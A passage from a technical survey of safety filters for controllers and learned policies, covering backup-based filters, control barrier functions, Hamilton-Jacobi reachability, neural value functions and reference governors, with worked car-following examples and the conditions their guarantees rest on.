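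Switching later has no advantage if the backup is already as good as possible. With full braking as the backup and enough time to simulate it, the car can recover from every safe state. Any path that stays safe until a late switch therefore also passes the shield's test after one step. In the 7 m example with a policy that always proposes +2, gatekeeper brakes at −2 m/s², as the shield does.

To allow this extra freedom, gatekeeper has to predict the policy's actions until the switch, whereas the shield needs to know only the present one. In the example with gentle braking, the car spends about a second in states from which the backup alone would fail, and it relies on the policy to brake as predicted. A policy that explores at random or updates its parameters during that second could cause a violation. The system can avoid this by storing the predicted actions and following them, but then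 the learner cannot affect the car's actions until the next search succeeds.

### Backup barrier functions

A backup controller can also limit the action while running only in simulation. In *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) simulate the backup from the current state and measure the margin to every limit along the simulated path. The filter picks the action closest to the policy's proposal that does not reduce these margins too quickly. The smaller a margin is, the more slowly it may shrink, which is the usual rule for a barrier function.

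For the car with full braking as the backup, the margin that matters is the distance above 2 m at which braking would end:

h = Δs − 2 − Δv²/4

When the gap is 7 m and closing at 4 m/s, h is 1 m. In continuous time, an acceleration u changes h by −4 − 2u metres per second. If h may fall by at most αh per second, the filter must keep u ≤ α/2 − 2. With α = 1 it brakes at 1.5 m/s², and with α = 4 it coasts. By choosing α, the designer can get early, gentle corrections or late, hard ones, whereas a shield always applies the full backup action.

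The constraints are linear in the action for many plants, including most vehicles and robots, so the filter only has to solve a quadratic program. But it has to calculate how the current action affects the whole simulated path, and it checks only finitely many points on that path.

The safe set consists of all states from which the backup succeeds, so its size depends on the backup controller. Chen and colleagues compared these sets with the ones computed by slower methods that approximate the largest safe set. They found that a good backup controller produces a set close to the largest one in many practical problems.

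### How often each filter leaves the policy alone

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares shielding, gatekeeper and backup barrier functions using the same policies and backups. It proves that gatekeeper accepts the policy's action in every state where the shield does, because the shield's single switching time is one of those that gatekeeper tests. Gatekeeper also accepts the action wherever the backup barrier function leaves it unchanged, except possibly at the edge of that region.

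In the first simulation, a robot must travel down a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through it at twice the robot's top speed. The backup controller makes the robot retreat into a side pocket. In the second, a car drives in a clear motorway lane, and the backup controller makes it change lanes, although the adjacent lane contains a moving obstacle.

| Filter | Policy left alone, hallway | Reached the goal, hallway | Policy left alone, motorway |
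|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | no | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% |

In the hallway, the shield and the barrier function sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so it never got through. With gatekeeper, the robot entered the pocket once and left as soon as the simulation showed that a later switch to the backup would still be safe. On the motorway, the shield and the barrier function started unnecessary lane changes.

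Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to "safety evaluation on backup". The other two filters judge the policy by whether the backup would work now or one step from now, even when the policy itself would remain safe. Gatekeeper can search over switching times quickly by simulating all candidates in parallel. It took 1.30 ms per step in the hallway, compared with 1.31 ms for the shield and 10.33 ms for the barrier function.

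These percentages are weak evidence of how the filters would rank elsewhere. They average five runs per scenario, and in both scenarios the backup is much worse than the policy, which favours gatekeeper. Panagou, a co-author of the comparison, also co-developed gatekeeper. Gatekeeper's search also needs a longer forecast. In the hallway, it may look up to 22 s ahead (10 s with the policy and 12 s with the backup), while the shield looks about 12 s ahead. With a much shorter search horizon or a coarse grid of switching times, gatekeeper behaves almost like the shield.

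### Recovering when no plan exists

A strong gust or an unlucky starting state can put the plant where no plan can satisfy the limits. A predictive filter with hard limits then finds no solution. The obvious remedy is to soften the limits by computing the smallest total violation that makes a plan possible, then allowing the filter exactly that much.

Wabersich and Zeilinger point out in *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) that this guarantees that the problem has a solution, but not that the system recovers. Suppose the best plan violates a limit by 10 cm six steps ahead. One step later, the same violation is five steps ahead and still 10 cm, so the total violation has not fallen, and nothing in the problem ensures that it ever will.

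Their version makes two changes. First, it tightens the limits more with each predicted step. If the tightening grows by 1 cm per step, the limit is 1 cm looser when the violation in the example is five steps away, so the plan now needs only 9 cm. Second, it adds a barrier function h_f that is positive outside the terminal set. In a region around the set, some allowed action can always reduce h_f, so a plan that ends there can be extended by an action that brings it closer to the set.

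The total that the filter minimises is

h_PB(x) = min [α_f ξ(N) + ‖ξ(0)‖ + … + ‖ξ(N−1)‖]

where ξ(i) is the violation of the tightened limits at predicted step i, ξ(N) is the amount by which h_f exceeds zero at the end, and α_f is a weight. The filter computes this minimum first and then finds the action closest to the policy's proposal that needs no larger violations. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that, if α_f is large enough, h_PB falls at every step until the state converges to the set where it is zero. In that set the original filter has a solution again. The function h_PB is therefore itself a barrier function, which gives the method its name. The name has a second use: *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) applies it to barrier functions built from a simulated backup controller.

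The proof covers starting states up to a certain value of h_PB and assumes no further disturbances. In a simulation, a car started outside its limits of 2 m from the centre line and 45° in heading. The car returned to the safe set from every tested starting point at the edge of the recoverable region.

Recovery does not undo the violation. For the car that is 5 m behind and closing at 4 m/s, even the best plan lets the gap shrink to 1 m. That is acceptable if the 2 m limit includes a reserve, but not if contact occurs at 2 m.

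### Adding stability

A plant can stay within its limits and still behave badly, for instance by oscillating between them. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds one constraint that makes the plant settle at a target whatever the policy proposes.

They give every plan a cost J, which adds up the distance from the target over the planned steps plus a terminal cost for everything after them. The filter accepts only plans with J below a bound. If V(t) is the cost of the plan chosen at time t and ℓ(t) is the part due to the present step, the next bound can be

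J_B(t+1) = V(t) − ζℓ(t)

with ζ between a small positive minimum and 1. Suppose the present plan costs 100, of which 20 falls on the present step. Continuing the old plan with a suitable terminal controller would cost at most 80. With ζ = 0.1 the bound is 98, so a plan always exists and the policy can use up to 18 units to pursue its own aims. With ζ = 1 the bound is 80 and the policy may have no room at all.

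The chosen cost falls by at least ζℓ at every step and can't go below zero, so the tracking cost ℓ must approach zero and the plant must approach its target. Adding up these decreases shows that the total tracking cost over the whole run is at most the initial plan's cost divided by the smallest ζ. If the smallest ζ is 0.1, this limit is ten times the initial plan's cost.

This form of the constraint lets the plant pass through the target and move away again, as long as some of the bound remains. Milios and colleagues call it bounded convergence and suggest it for collecting data, where each run should end near a known state. They offer a stricter form, uniform asymptotic stability, for driver assistance. It ties the bound to the present state, so a plant that has reached the target has to stay there.

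They tested bounded convergence on two lane changes by a simulated human driver, with a reference path as the moving target. For the first five seconds, the filter passed the driver's steering through, including very harsh movements. After that, the driver's inputs would have made the car unstable, so the filter corrected them and kept the car on its path, with ζ at its minimum of 0.1 to leave the driver as much control as possible.

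## Filters based on barrier functions and reachability

An action governor tests only whether the next state lies in the safe set. Barrier functions and value functions measure how far each state is from the edge of that set, so a filter can start correcting the policy before the plant reaches the edge.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a plant stays inside such a set exactly when h does not decrease at any point on the edge. One early extension required that h never decrease inside the set either. That is needlessly strict, because a car 100 m behind another could never use up any of its margin. The modern version lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

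dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. For h to be a control barrier function, every state must have an allowed action that satisfies this condition.

Any controller that satisfies the condition keeps the plant in the set, provided that its action does not change too abruptly with the state and that h has a nonzero slope everywhere on the edge. An example shows why the slope must be nonzero. Suppose a plant moves to the right at 1 m/s whatever the action, and the limit is x ≤ 0. The function h = −x³ is positive inside the limit and negative outside it, and inside the set it satisfies the condition with α(h) = 3h^(2/3). The plant still crosses the limit, because the slope of h is zero at x = 0 and so dh/dt is zero there even though the plant is moving outwards.

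In discrete time, with x⁺ for the next state and γ between 0 and 1, the usual condition is

h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x)

If h(x) is at least zero, so is the right-hand side, and the next state is also in the set. With γ = 1, the right-hand side is zero, and the condition becomes the action governor's requirement that the next state stay in the set. The two methods differ mainly in how engineers obtain the set. Fang and colleagues note that work on barrier functions mostly uses continuous-time models and does not use the set computations that action governors use.

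### How early the filter brakes

For the car-following model, the margin from the backup barrier example is a suitable function while the gap is closing:

h = Δs − 2 − Δv²/4

When the gap is 7 m and the closing speed is 4 m/s, h is 1 m. An acceleration u then makes the next value of h equal to −(u² + 34u)/64, and the filter requires this to be at least 1 − γ. The table shows the largest acceleration that satisfies this condition and how close a car coasting at the same closing speed can get before the filter corrects it.

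| γ | Largest allowed action at 7 m | Filter lets the car coast down to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m/s² | 7 m |
| 0.5 | −0.97 m/s² | 8 m |
| 0.1 | −1.79 m/s² | 16 m |
| 0 | −2 m/s² | no distance |

Each step of coasting lowers h by 1 m, which the condition permits only if γh is at least 1 m. This gives the distances in the last column. With γ = 0, h may never fall, so the filter brakes fully whenever the car is closing at this speed, at any distance.

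All these filters protect the same set of states. A small γ makes the filter intervene in more of those states, but corrections start gently, and the car approaches the edge without reaching it. In continuous time, α has the same role. If α is a constant times h, the matching γ is roughly that constant times the time step, so a constant of 4 per second corresponds to γ = 1 with steps of 0.25 s.

Full braking never lowers h in this model, so an allowed action exists for every γ as long as the car starts in the safe set. Outside the set, with γ above zero, the condition requires h to rise back towards zero. Ames and colleagues count this recovery among the practical advantages of barrier functions, but the condition cannot always be met. At 5 m and 4 m/s, h is −1. With γ = 0.5 it would have to rise to −0.5 in one step, and even full braking leaves it at −1. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard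 and colleagues, 2025) notes that engineers can choose to impose the condition only inside the set. The safety proof still works, but the plant may not return to the set after a violation.

### Why the filter is a quadratic program

Many machines are control-affine, which means that the action enters their equations linearly:

dx/dt = f₀(x) + G(x)u

The rate of change of h is then also linear in u, however complicated f₀, G and h are. The filter only has to solve

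choose u to minimise ‖u − u₁‖²

subject to ∇h(x)·(f₀(x) + G(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

This is a quadratic program with one constraint, and without limits on the action its solution is a short formula. In discrete time, the constraint depends on the action through h(x⁺), which may be nonlinear in the action. Schoellig and colleagues show that the problem stays convex if h(x⁺) is concave in the action, as it is when the plant is linear and h is concave. The car meets this condition.

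The formula can return an action outside the actuators' limits. Suppose two actuators can each deliver between 0 and 1, safety requires a total of 1.5, and the policy proposes (0.6, 0). The formula splits the missing 0.9 equally and returns (1.05, 0.45). Clipping the first value to 1 leaves a total of 1.45, which is too low. In *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026) fix the saturated actuator at its limit and give the rest of the correction to the others, which here yields (1, 0.5). They prove that this method finds the exact optimum in at most n passes for n actuators, if the proposed action is within the limits.

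They also give an exact test for whether any solution exists. If the condition fails even with every actuator at whichever of its limits raises h the most, no allowed action satisfies it. General-purpose solvers do not always distinguish this case from a numerical failure, which requires a different response.

### When no allowed action is left

Having a solution at one step does not guarantee one at the next. Suppose the filter uses the simpler function h = Δs − 2, the distance above the legal minimum, with γ = 0.5. The car is again 7 m behind and closing at 4 m/s, and the policy proposes full acceleration at every step. The filter accepts +2 m/s² for three steps. The gap is then 3.44 m and the closing speed is 5.5 m/s, so satisfying the filter's condition would require braking at 21 m/s², more than ten times the limit.

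This h ignores speed, so it is positive in some states where a constraint violation is already unavoidable. The filter's one-step calculation does not reveal the mistake until it is too late to prevent the violation. The engineer has to prove in advance that every state with h ≥ 0 has an allowed action, which is the same problem as finding a controlled invariant set.

Another defect of the simple function is its high relative degree. The relative degree is the number of times one must differentiate h before the action appears. Here it is 2, because the first derivative of the gap is the relative speed and the second contains the acceleration. In continuous time, the barrier condition for this h does not contain the action, so the filter has nothing to adjust. In the sampled model the action does appear, but one step of full braking changes the gap by only 6 cm.

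A high-order barrier function adds the missing derivative. The designer requires

dh/dt + kh ≥ 0

and treats the left-hand side as a new barrier function. For the car, the closing speed may then be at most k times the spare gap. The action now appears, but its limits can still cause trouble. On the edge of the new set, the car has to brake at k times its closing speed. At 4 m/s, k = 1 would need braking of 4 m/s², twice what is available. With k = 0.5, the car needs only 2 m/s², but it must keep a gap of 10 m where 6 m would do, and the filter still fails at higher speeds. Replacing kh with 2√h solves both problems. The required braking is then 2 m/s² at every speed, and the new set is the one given by the stopping distance.

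Few machines have such a convenient formula. Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026), in *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety*, list several alternatives, including designs that extend a safe velocity command step by step to the real input, and filters built on a reduced model. They develop the reduced-model approach for plants with a fast part and a slow part, such as a robot arm whose motor currents settle much faster than its joints move. They design the filter as if the currents settled instantly, but require the barrier condition to hold with some margin. They prove that the full plant then stays safe if the fast part is fast enough and starts close enough to its equilibrium. The faster it is, the larger the set of states the proof covers. Backup barrier functions handle action limits differently, by simulating a controller that respects them.

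### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set and a function V that describes it. Let ℓ(x) be the current safety margin, for example the gap minus 2 m. V(x) is the smallest margin the plant will ever have, starting from state x, under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbances, if any. The safe set is the set of states where V(x) ≥ 0.

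For a discrete-time plant without disturbances, V satisfies what Oh and colleagues call the safety Bellman equation:

V(x) = min{ℓ(x), max_u V(f(x, u))}

The worst margin is the smaller of the present margin and the worst margin that follows the best next action. A computer can start with V = ℓ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. For the car at 7 m and 4 m/s, V starts at 5 m and falls to 3.25 m after two rounds, 2 m after four and 1 m after eight, where it stays. After k rounds, the states with V ≥ 0 are those that remain after k rounds of the shrinking recursion, so here too, stopping early gives a set that is too large. The final value of 1 m equals h because the stopping distance already assumes the best possible braking.

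The simplest filter based on V passes the policy's action unchanged while V is positive and, when V reaches zero, replaces it with the action that maximises the future margin. No filter that protects the largest safe set can intervene later. In a sampled system, however, the filter has to check V at the state the proposed action would lead to, not only at the present state. At 7 m, for example, V is 1 m, so a filter that checked only the present state would pass an acceleration of +2 m/s², and one step later V would be −1.1 m.

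Such a switch produces sudden, full corrections, which Oh and colleagues wanted to avoid in an assistant for human racing drivers. If V has no kinks, it is itself a barrier function for the largest safe set, and a filter can use it with any γ above zero. The car's V has no kinks, but if a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, its V can have a kink where the better side changes.

V is hard to compute. The usual solvers store it on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) say that computing V typically took minutes to hours per case in earlier robotics applications, so engineers had to compute it once and look it up later. A stored V becomes unreliable when the wind changes or a new obstacle appears. Their GPU solver recomputes V while the robot runs. It took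 9 ms for a standard problem with three state variables, in which one aircraft avoids another, and 16 ms for a pursuit problem with four, using 31 grid points per axis.

The four-variable grid has almost a million cells, and a six-variable grid with the same spacing would need 890 million. Faster hardware therefore helps with small problems much more than it raises the number of dimensions a grid can handle.

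### Neural value functions

A neural network can represent V without a grid. Its training relies on the continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman equation. With τ for the time remaining until a fixed horizon T, it reads:

max{∂V/∂τ − H, V − ℓ} = 0, with H = max_u min_w ∇V·f(x, u, w)

At τ = 0, V equals ℓ. DeepReach, the best-known method, picks random states and times and adjusts the network to bring the residual ∂V/∂τ − H close to zero. It needs the plant's equations, but the computation it requires does not grow directly with the number of grid cells.

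Training never makes the error exactly zero, and its sign matters. If the network's V is too low, the filter intervenes unnecessarily. If it is 0.3 m too high everywhere in the car-following model, the filter lets the gap shrink to 1.7 m. DeepReach penalizes errors of both signs equally. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, change the training in two ways:

- They compute V as ℓ minus τ times a positive network output, so it can never exceed the present margin.
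- They penalize the residual whenever it is above −ε, where ε is a small safety margin.

If the residual is nowhere positive, the learned V lies below the true one, so every state that the filter treats as safe is safe. Penalizing only positive residuals would favor a network that classifies every state as unsafe. Givens and colleagues got this result when they left out the loss terms that prevent it.

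In their tests with two aircraft, ConDR's value was at or below the true one in 96% of states with three state variables and 99% with six, compared with 66% and 47% for DeepReach. They then used the networks as filters, starting from states known to be safe, against a pursuer that also used a learned strategy. In the three-variable problem, collisions fell from 21.5% without a filter to 4.0% with DeepReach and 0.4% with ConDR. In the six-variable version, they fell from 16.0% to 9.8% with DeepReach and 7.8% with ConDR. The one-sided training clearly helped, with almost no extra interventions. But an exact V would have prevented these collisions, and a filter that still allows collisions nearly 8% of the time cannot replace one with a safety proof.

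Other methods have been tested on systems with more dimensions. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, tested theirs on a system with 40 state variables, and *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate value functions on benchmarks with up to 80. Many methods learn from repeated Bellman updates that discount the future, and a discount factor closer to one makes V more accurate but training less stable. Lee and colleagues avoid this trade-off by splitting the horizon into short time slices and training one slice at a time, backwards from the end. Samples are sparse in high-dimensional spaces, and Lee and colleagues warn that the resulting errors can make unsafe states look safe.

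### Verifying a learned function

A learned barrier function needs a proof that it meets two requirements at every state, not only at those in the training data. It must be negative wherever the plant breaks a limit, and wherever it is not negative, some allowed action must satisfy the barrier condition.

In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) prove both by dividing the state space into small pieces. On each piece, they compute linear upper and lower bounds on the network, its slope and the plant's equations. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the algorithm splits the piece and tries again. It can also find a counterexample, which engineers can add to the training data.

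For one network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, this took 1.7 s, compared with 635 s for a solver that uses the exact equations. A network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons took 145 s, and the exact solver timed out. The hardest benchmark had a small network but needed three million pieces and 36 minutes, so network size is not the only obstacle. The number of pieces can also grow quickly with the number of state variables.

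For larger plants, engineers often accept a statistical guarantee instead of a proof. Givens and colleagues prove that if the residual is at most δ everywhere, the learned V is too high by at most δT, so the filter is safe if it treats all states with V ≤ δT as unsafe. They estimated δ from 200,000 random points. With 99.9% confidence, the estimate holds for 99% of the sampled space, but the proof requires it to hold everywhere. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) describes a related method by Lin and Bansal that certifies the filter's behaviour as a whole. The method finds a threshold for V above which the plant stays safe with high probability, up to a fixed time horizon.

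Such percentages depend on how the test states were randomly sampled, but a running system does not visit states at random. Under a filter that interferes as little as possible, the system is often at the edge of the safe set, where a small error in V matters most. Training may also drive a policy toward a region where the filter is too permissive, because the reward is higher there.

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) discusses methods that combine formal verification with a search for such failures during training. It points out that a local search may find only a small fraction of the failures in a high-dimensional space.

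### The filter families compared

The families differ mainly in when they perform the difficult computation. The guarantees in the table depend on a correct model and a suitable starting state.

| Family | Offline work | Online work | Model needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action governor | Compute a safe set | One-step optimisation | Plant, disturbance bound | All future steps, any policy |
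| Reference governor | Compute admissible state–setpoint pairs | A few divisions or a small optimisation | Plant with its fixed controller | All future steps, any requested setpoint |
| Predictive filter | Find a small terminal set | Plan many steps ahead | Plant | All future steps, any policy |
| Backup simulation | Design a backup controller and its invariant set | Simulate the backup | Plant or accurate simulator | All future steps, where the backup works |
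| Barrier function | Find h and prove it valid under the action limits | Usually a small quadratic program | Plant, preferably control-affine | All future steps, if h is valid |
| Hamilton–Jacobi grid | Solve for V on a grid | Look up V | Plant with few state variables, disturbance bound | Largest safe set, up to grid error |
| Neural barrier or value function | Train, then verify | Evaluate the network, often with a small optimisation | Plant or simulator | A proof if verification succeeds, otherwise at best a probability |

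A barrier function is usually easier to obtain than a full Hamilton–Jacobi solution, but Schoellig and colleagues note that it generally covers only part of the largest safe set. Weekly and Bayen suggest combining reachability with predictive filtering by using a Hamilton–Jacobi set as the predictive filter's terminal set, which would allow a shorter planning horizon.

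## Disturbances, model errors and the conditions on the guarantee

The safety proofs for governors and filters are conditional. For an action governor, the constraints hold at every time step if all of the following are true:

- The plant starts in the safe set.
- The set is really controlled invariant, or returnable under a backup policy.
- The model is correct and every disturbance stays within its bound.
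- The governor knows the plant's state and, for a piecewise model, which piece applies.
- The solver finishes in time.
- The actuator carries out the computed action.

For the guarantee to be useful, the system must also stay within its limits between time steps, and those limits must describe the real hazard. The mathematics can't establish that any of these conditions hold for a particular car or robot, and a single false one can be enough to cause a crash.

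### A safe start

In their 2021 cruise-control study, Li and colleagues begin every training run inside the safe set. On a road, traffic can put the car outside that set at any moment. For example, a car may be 40 m behind the leading car when a third vehicle, travelling 6 m/s slower, pulls in 8 m ahead. The gap to the vehicle ahead then drops from 40 m to 8 m in one time step, and no bound on the leading car's acceleration covers such a jump. The proof has to be applied again from the new state. If that state lies outside the safe set, the proof does not apply, and the car needs a filter that can return it to the set.

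If the set is not truly invariant, for example because the recursion that computed it stopped too early, the failure is harder to notice because the plant starts inside the set.

### Allowing for a leading car that brakes

The 2021 study treats the leading car's acceleration as the disturbance w. With a time step of 0.5 s, the model reads:

Δs(t+1) = Δs(t) + 0.5 Δv(t) + 0.125 (w(t) − u(t))

Δv(t+1) = Δv(t) + 0.5 (w(t) − u(t))

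The following car's acceleration u must stay between −3 and 3 m/s². Li and colleagues assume that w stays between −1.5 and 1.5 m/s², a range they took from FTP75, a standard speed profile for city driving.

If the leading car holds its speed, full braking reduces the closing speed by 3 m/s every second. If the leading car brakes at 1.5 m/s², the reduction is only 1.5 m/s every second. Getting rid of a closing speed of 6 m/s then takes 4 s instead of 2 s, and uses up 12 m of gap instead of 6 m. With the 2 m minimum gap from the earlier examples, the safe set for a closing car changes from Δs ≥ 2 + Δv²/6 to

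Δs ≥ 2 + Δv²/3

Suppose the gap is 15 m, the cars are closing at 6 m/s, and the policy proposes full acceleration. A governor that assumes the leading car holds its speed would accept this, because the next gap would be 11.6 m and the required gap only 11.4 m. A robust governor tests the next state with w = −1.5, which gives both the smallest gap and the highest closing speed, so it has to command braking at about 2.5 m/s².

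The bound describes typical city driving, and cars can brake harder than it allows. The proof does not cover a leading car that brakes at 4 m/s², for example. The closing speed then rises by 1 m/s every second, even if the following car brakes as hard as it is allowed to. If the following car starts with a gap 12 m above the minimum and is closing at 6 m/s, it reaches the minimum gap after about 1.7 s and is then closing at 7.7 m/s.

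The other conditions matter as much. The table shows the gap the car would need at a measured closing speed of 6 m/s if one thing went wrong while the leading car braked at 1.5 m/s².

| What goes wrong | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.0 m |
| The sensor reads the gap 1 m too long | 15.0 m |
| The true closing speed is 6.5 m/s | 16.1 m |
| The solver is one step late and the car coasts meanwhile | 20.4 m |
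| The brakes deliver 2 m/s² instead of 3 | 38.0 m |

Weak brakes are by far the worst of these, because they leave a relative deceleration of only 0.5 m/s². A governor designed for a dry road could therefore fail on a wet one even if its software has no errors.

The solver in the 2021 study took about 30 ms on average, well within the half-second step. But the proof requires every solution to arrive in time, and a low average does not rule out late ones. A safe default action, such as full braking, removes much of this risk.

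For piecewise models, Li and colleagues assumed in 2022 that the governor is given the true current state and mode (the region whose equations apply). Their example includes a spring that softens beyond 1.75 m. If a sensor reads 1.74 m when the true position is 1.76 m, the governor predicts with the wrong equations.

### Between time steps

The proofs for sampled models cover only the sampling instants, and the car's gap can fall slightly below its limit between them. *Integrated Adaptive Control and Reference Governors for Constrained Systems with State-Dependent Uncertainties* (Zhao, Kolmanovsky and Hovakimyan, 2022) gives a general remedy for reference governors on linear plants.

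Let A be the closed-loop matrix in continuous time and x_v the steady state for the current setpoint v. While v stays constant, the state moves in a time τ by

x(t+τ) − x(t) = (e^{Aτ} − I)(x(t) − x_v)

Between samples, the state can stray from its last sampled value by at most the largest size of the first factor within one time step, multiplied by the largest size of the second. Tightening every state limit by this amount, and the action limits by a matching amount, ensures that the original limits also hold between samples. For a plant with dx/dt = v − x and |v − x| ≤ 1, the margin is 0.095 for a time step of 0.1 s, but only 0.005 for a step of 0.005 s. Zhao and colleagues used the shorter step in their simulation and left the margin out.

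### Limits that miss the hazard

A governor enforces only the inequalities the designer specifies. The 2021 cruise-control study limits the headway time, the gap divided by the following car's speed, to between 1 and 2 s. At 20 m/s, gaps of 15 m and 45 m both violate these limits. When the leading car pulls away, the governor may have to make the following car accelerate, even though a longer gap is not dangerous.

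The opposite mistake is to leave out a limit that safety depends on. *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* (Castroviejo-Fernandez, Li and colleagues, 2024) simulates a transport aircraft with ice on its wings, which increased drag by about 50% and reduced lift by about 100%. The reference governor kept the aircraft's speed and pitch rate within their limits, but the ice significantly affected the states that had no limits, so the aircraft could still be unsafe to fly.

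### Uncertain parameters

Some model errors are not forces from outside but wrong numbers in the equations, such as an unknown mass. In 2022 Li and colleagues wrote the uncertain matrices as mixtures of known ones:

A = θ₁A₁ + … + θₙAₙ, B = θ₁B₁ + … + θₙBₙ

The weights θ are unknown, but none is negative and they add up to 1. For a given state and action, the next state is therefore the average of the n known models' predictions, weighted by θ. If all n predictions lie in one convex piece of the safe set, every such average does too. The governor therefore needs to check only the n known models, the vertices, to cover infinitely many possible models.

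An engineer could instead treat the parameter error as an additional disturbance, but this is usually more cautious. Suppose the car's brakes deliver between 80% and 100% of the commanded deceleration. The error is then at most 0.6 m/s² at full braking and zero when the car coasts, but a fixed disturbance bound would have to allow for 0.6 m/s² all the time. At a closing speed of 6 m/s, the vertex check would let the car coast for one step at any gap above about 30.5 m, while the disturbance version would require 32.9 m.

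The vertex check is also somewhat more conservative than necessary. It allows for every parameter value at each step, so it covers even a mass whose value jumps between steps.

### When the state is only an estimate

Many machines can't measure their whole state. A position sensor, for instance, does not measure speed. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2022), in *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems*, combine a predictive safety filter with an observer, an algorithm that runs a model alongside the plant and corrects it with each measurement. The observer supplies an estimate x̂ and a bound e on its error. One version of the bound follows a simple rule:

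e(t+1) = ρe(t) + c

The factor ρ is below 1, and c accounts for the disturbances and the sensor noise. In Brunke and colleagues' simulation, ρ was 0.67. If c were 0.02, for example, the bound would settle at about 0.06 whatever its starting value. They compute the bound in up to three ways and use the smallest result.

The filter then plans as usual, but adds two margins around every planned state. One covers the estimation error, and the other covers how far the disturbances and the observer's corrections can push the estimate from the plan. The limits must hold for every true state within the combined margins. If the filter finds no full-length plan, it falls back on shorter ones, as the original predictive filter does.

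The theorem requires a plan at the first step and a valid bound on the initial estimation error. The simulation used a mass on a nonlinear spring, with only its position measured. The filter kept the position within ±0.85 while the proposed input was an arbitrary sine wave. However, the initial estimate was exact, so the simulation tested how the filter handles noise but not how it performs after starting with a poor estimate of the speed.

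### Estimating the disturbance and cancelling it

A large disturbance bound shrinks the set of admissible setpoints and can leave it empty. But large disturbances often change slowly. Castroviejo-Fernandez and colleagues use an observer to estimate both the disturbance and the state, and subtract the disturbance estimate from the control signal. The reference governor then has to allow only for the estimation errors.

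The new governor was tested on the pitch control of an aircraft flying at 0.8 times the speed of sound. The disturbance could be equivalent to as much as 26° of elevator deflection, but could change by only about 1° per second. Both the new governor and a conventional robust one kept the angle of attack within 2°, but the new one let the aircraft follow its commands faster.

The errors change as the observer settles, so the governor uses a different admissible set at each of the first 200 steps and the same set after that. Castroviejo-Fernandez and colleagues prove that a setpoint from one set, held constant, is still admissible in the next, so the old setpoint remains a safe fallback. But the method needs a bound on how fast the disturbance changes, and a sudden fault, such as an elevator jumping by 5°, would violate that bound.

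Zhao and colleagues cancel the uncertainty with an adaptive controller and prove that the real plant then stays within a fixed distance of an ideal model. The governor therefore uses the ideal model with tighter limits. In their F-16 example, the limit on the angle of attack shrinks from 4° to 3.96°. The elevator loses more, because about 4° of its 25° range is reserved for the cancellation.

In simulation, a governor that ignored the uncertainty broke the limits on the angle of attack and on a control surface. A robust governor kept within the limits but stayed far from the commanded angles. An adaptive governor also kept within the limits, and it tracked the commands best of the three.

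The theory does not fully cover that run. The bounds assume that the controller updates its estimate every 10 microseconds, but the simulated controller updated it every millisecond. One of the conditions holds only for setpoints below about 1.9°, while the simulation used setpoints of 9° and 6.5°. The computed bounds held anyway, which suggests that the theory's conditions are stricter than necessary, but one simulation does not prove that the bounds always hold outside them.

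### Learning how large a change is safe

*Safe Learning Reference Governor* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses no model of the plant's motion. The paper applies the governor to a fuel truck with a half-full tank, which is prone to roll over because the liquid sloshes to one side in a turn. The governor constrains the load transfer ratio, which is the difference between the loads on the right and left tyres divided by the truck's weight. When the ratio reaches 1 or −1, the wheels on one side are about to lift.

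The method relies on a function D that gives the largest distance the output will ever move from its present steady value if the setpoint changes by δv while the truck's state is δx away from equilibrium. The change is safe if D is no larger than d, the distance from that steady value to the nearest limit.

Nobody knows D in advance, but Liu and colleagues assume a known limit L on its steepness. (They also treat a more general condition with an exponent.) Each measured response D_i at a point z_i = (v_i, δv_i, δx_i) then gives an upper bound everywhere else:

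D(z) ≤ D_i + L‖z − z_i‖

Before it has any data, the governor uses D = 0 for a change of zero. Suppose the truck is in a steady turn with a ratio of 0.4, so that d = 0.6, and L is 0.3 per degree of steering-wheel angle. The governor can then allow a change of 2°. If it measures that this change moved the ratio by at most 0.05, it can next time allow a change of up to 3.8° in the same direction from the same steady turn, because 0.05 + 0.3 × 1.8 is just under 0.6.

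New data can only lower the upper bound, which never falls below the true D. The constraints therefore hold from the first step of learning, and longer training only makes the governor less conservative. If the governor finds no setpoint change it can verify as safe, it keeps the old setpoint.

In the simulation, a truck driving at 25 m/s received steering-wheel commands that switched between 50° left and 50° right every 20 s. At first the governor allowed almost no steering. After training, the truck reached the commanded angle fairly quickly, and the load transfer ratio came up to its limit without crossing it.

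The weak point is the choice of L, because the proof holds only if D is nowhere steeper than L. Liu and colleagues estimated the steepness at 80 sampled points and found that L had to exceed 0.28. They then ran the method with L set to 0.3 and 0.5. Sampling can show that a value is too low but not that it is high enough, and 0.3 is only 7% above the estimate. A larger L is safer but makes learning slower.

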